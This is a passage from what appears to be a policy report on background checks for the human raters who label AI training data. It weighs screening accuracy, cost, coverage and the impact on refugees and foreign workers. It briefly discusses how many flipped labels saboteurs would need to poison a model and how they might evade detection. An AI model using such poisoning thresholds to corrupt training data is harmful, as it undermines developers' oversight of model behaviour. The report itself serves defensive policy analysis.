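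If the vendor excluded everyone the check flagged, it would lose more than 55 honest raters for each saboteur it removed. For half of those excluded to be saboteurs, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one honest rater in 1,100.

Screening a smaller group produces fewer mistakes, but a flag becomes more reliable only if saboteurs are more common in that group. They might be, since a saboteur would have reason to seek out sensitive work. The table compares the full check with one on 9,000 people who do such work. In the last row, a human reviews each flagged person, keeping 90% of the real saboteurs on the list and clearing 90% of the innocent people.

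| Group screened | Saboteurs in the group | Saboteurs excluded | Honest people excluded | Share of excluded people who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 900,000, with 0.1% malicious | 900 | 810 | 44,955 | 1.8% |
| 9,000, with 0.1% malicious | 9 | about 8 | about 450 | 1.8% |
| 9,000, with 1% malicious | 90 | 81 | about 446 | 15% |
| 9,000, with 1% malicious and a human review | 90 | about 73 | about 45 | 62% |

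In the last two rows, another 810 malicious raters elsewhere on the platform face no background check. If they only compare answers and do an average amount of work, they handle about 0.09% of the labels. In most experiments where reversed labels changed a model, the attackers controlled at least several per cent of the labels. The 810 raters would be more worrying if many of them joined the same small project.

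The cost of vetting matters less than which workers it would exclude. If each check cost $30, screening everyone would cost $27 million, or about $33,000 for each saboteur found. If half the workforce were replaced each year, the vendor would pay another $13.5 million annually to screen the new workers. Screening only the 9,000 would cost $270,000.

A right of review would be fairly cheap even with mass screening. Spending an hour on each of the 45,765 flagged people would keep about 25 full-time reviewers busy for a year. A vendor should be able to afford that, though an hour may not be enough to tell a saboteur from someone who has bad credit through bad luck.

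### How well background checks predict sabotage

A 90% success rate is probably an overestimate. No study appears to have tested how well background checks predict sabotage by raters, and even the evidence from national security work is thin.

One of the largest datasets comes from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Its *Behavioral Analysis of Background Investigations (BABI) Study Phases I and II* examined more than 47,000 US investigations of people who needed access to classified information, looking for differences between cases that officials decided favourably and unfavourably. This can show which debts or convictions lead officials to refuse someone, but not whether the people they refused would have done any harm. Officials seldom find that out, because those people never get the access.

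Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, asked whether the US Defense Department should give psychological assessments to all applicants. They reviewed published research, interviewed nine experts and found solid evidence that some traits, such as a tendency towards anger, are related to insider attacks. But much of the research looks back at people who had already attacked, and few people with these traits ever carry out an attack.

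A trait can be much more common among malicious raters than among honest ones and still be nearly useless for screening. Suppose 60% of the 900 malicious raters had a bad temper, compared with 10% of the honest ones. About 90,450 raters would then have a bad temper, and only 540 of them (0.6%) would be malicious.

Baweja and colleagues concluded that large-scale screening was premature because good assessments need expert staff, applicants are likely to lie, and the process can put people off applying. They recommended starting with the highest-risk posts and using the first results to decide who needs a fuller evaluation, much like the human review in the example.

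Vetting can also miss people who change after they pass a check. INSA (2020), a US intelligence and national security association, writes that "insider threats are not just hired; they are grown", and recommends continuous evaluation, including monitoring of network use and behaviour. RAND (2019) also suggested that reviewing people's records continuously, rather than every few years, could cost less and work better. For raters who work from home, though, monitoring behaviour would be roughly the kind of monitoring that noyb is challenging.

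More monitoring doesn't necessarily catch more saboteurs. Gelman and colleagues warn that it can produce so many alerts that security staff overlook the important ones. They also describe careless insiders as the largest group and attribute 80% of those insiders' actions to human error, which criminal record checks would do little to prevent.

A vendor may learn more from a rater's work than from official records. MITRE (2024) warns that employers have little information about applicants, and that scoring them only on bad signs can wrongly flag many people. It suggests also counting favourable or "protective" factors, which for a rater could include months of careful answers on hidden test items. A patient saboteur could build such a record too, but would have to do a lot of honest work first.

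### Who would be covered

A rule for everyone who rates AI would be hard even to administer, because nobody has a reliable count of raters. A World Bank report cited by AlgorithmWatch estimated that there were between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers worldwide. Raters are only some of these workers, and such a wide range suggests that a register of raters would be difficult to compile.

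Different people who shape a model need different checks.

| Group | What one person can affect | Check that seems proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Preference raters | Mainly their own share of the labels | Proof of identity, with items assigned at random |
| Safety annotators | Examples of safe behaviour, sometimes including text they write | Proof of identity and a test in the subject |
| Writers of scoring guides | Every answer that a model grades with the guide | The same, plus a trial of each guide on trusted examples |
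| Reviewers | Every label they approve | The same as for the work they review, plus samples of their decisions |
| Users who press thumbs-up | Mainly a tiny share of the feedback | None on the person, but limits on how developers use the clicks |

A rule that required vetting for everyone who gives feedback would fail most clearly with users, because no government is going to run background checks on everyone who uses a chatbot. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* notes that people rarely regard users' feedback as work, even though companies use it to improve their models. Instead of vetting users, a rule could require developers to test how feedback changes a model before they rely on it.

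A rule limited to safety annotators has a different problem, because the same people may also do ordinary rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found that public sources don't report how far the two groups overlap. If a rater compares recipes one day and could be assigned to rate answers about self-harm the next, the vendor must either vet that person in advance or keep them off the second task. Vendors should be able to restrict tasks this way, since they already use their platforms to control who sees which tasks.

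Developers would also have a reason to describe sensitive projects as ordinary ones. Regulators could avoid much of the argument over which projects are sensitive by basing the rule on what a person can do rather than on the project's name. The rule might cover anyone who can add text to training data without independent review, write a scoring rule that a model will apply many times, approve other people's work, or read private conversations. It would cover the contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily because they read users' chats, whether or not a regulator considered rating flattery safety work. It should also cover a developer's own employees, since some of them write the most influential scoring rules.

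The narrowest option is to vet only the person who approves a batch for training, as aviation law does with the engineer who releases an aircraft. If 200 people approved all of Outlier's batches (an assumption for illustration), vetting them at $1,000 each would cost a developer $200,000. With the same 5% error rate as before, the check would wrongly flag about ten people, few enough for each to get a proper hearing.

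The approver could not personally judge thousands of preference labels, but could confirm that independent people had relabelled a random sample, that the logs recorded who did the work, and that someone had dealt with raters' warnings. But anyone who wanted to get bad data into a model would know whom to bribe or threaten, so the riskiest batches might need two signatures. Approvers would also need legal protection, because refusing a batch could delay a release worth far more to the developer than the approver's salary.

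Combining the last two options looks most workable, with an approver for each batch and checks on people who have particular kinds of access. Everyone else would need only proof of identity, which vendors such as Outlier already require.

### Raters in other countries

A government can't easily supervise a rater who works at home in another country, but it can regulate the company that sells the finished model. The EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI already impose duties on companies that serve their markets. A vetting law could do the same by requiring developers to show that an approved person had signed off on the training data, wherever the raters lived. Developers would then write the requirement into their contracts with vendors. SOMO found that large technology companies largely set the terms of such contracts, so both the requirement and its cost would probably reach raters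 quickly, unless the law made developers pay the cost.

Aviation has a precedent for this approach. In December 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule that requires foreign repair stations to conduct drug and alcohol tests on mechanics who maintain US airliners. The stations can apply for exemptions where local law conflicts with the rule. A labelling rule would need a similar provision, because a country might forbid a background check that a foreign regulator required. Enforcement would be harder than in aviation, because inspectors can visit a repair station but not hundreds of thousands of annotators' homes.

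Raters' rights would also have to apply abroad, or raters there would face the checks without the protections. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria use the GDPR to request their personal files. Two had worked for Sama, which has Dutch offices, and three for Teleperformance, which is headquartered in Paris. The researchers argue that the GDPR covers the companies' African workers because of these European links.

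Sama's reply included a folder of background checks, so at least one vendor already keeps such files. But the two Sama workers received noticeably different documents despite having similar jobs, and Teleperformance sent very little. The requests took from November 2024 to March 2025 and needed up to three follow-ups, and one of Teleperformance's replies contained a broken link. Tighanimine and colleagues think workers without legal support would be unlikely to get through this process. If a check wrongly flagged a rater in Nairobi, the rater would need the vendor to send the reasons automatically and to keep the account open during an appeal, at least for low-risk work.

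### Refugees, people without papers and whole countries

According to GIZ, AI depends on millions of data workers, concentrated in the Global South. Any rule that depends on official records would affect those workers most. A Syrian refugee may be unable to ask the government they fled for a police certificate, and their host country may have records for only the past few years. Social enterprises such as Humans in the Loop, which hires displaced people to label data, might lose much of their workforce.

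Missing documents could exclude more people than the check's mistakes would. If a tenth of Outlier's 900,000 raters couldn't get a police certificate, a rule requiring one would exclude 90,000 people before anyone looked at their conduct, twice the number of honest people the hypothetical check excluded. People without legal residence might also avoid a simple identity check if they feared the vendor would share the results with immigration authorities.

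Vendors might find it cheaper to leave a country than to investigate each worker there. Remotasks closed thousands of African accounts in 2024. No evidence links that decision to vetting, but it shows how quickly a platform can withdraw. Model quality could also fall, since a developer that stopped hiring in Kenya would find it harder to recruit people who speak Swahili every day to check answers in the language.

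Some people excluded by a vetting rule would probably rent accounts from people who had passed, and a strict rule would make those accounts more valuable. The developer would then have records of thorough checks on account holders who were not doing the work.

A rule could avoid much of this by accepting refugee registration documents and host-country identity cards, and by barring vendors from sharing identity checks with immigration authorities. It could also require vendors to judge people individually, except where sanctions or secrecy laws prevent it. People who can't complete a fuller check, such as refugees without a police certificate, could still do tasks that reveal nothing private and that several other raters also complete. For example, they could compare recipes but not read strangers' conversations.
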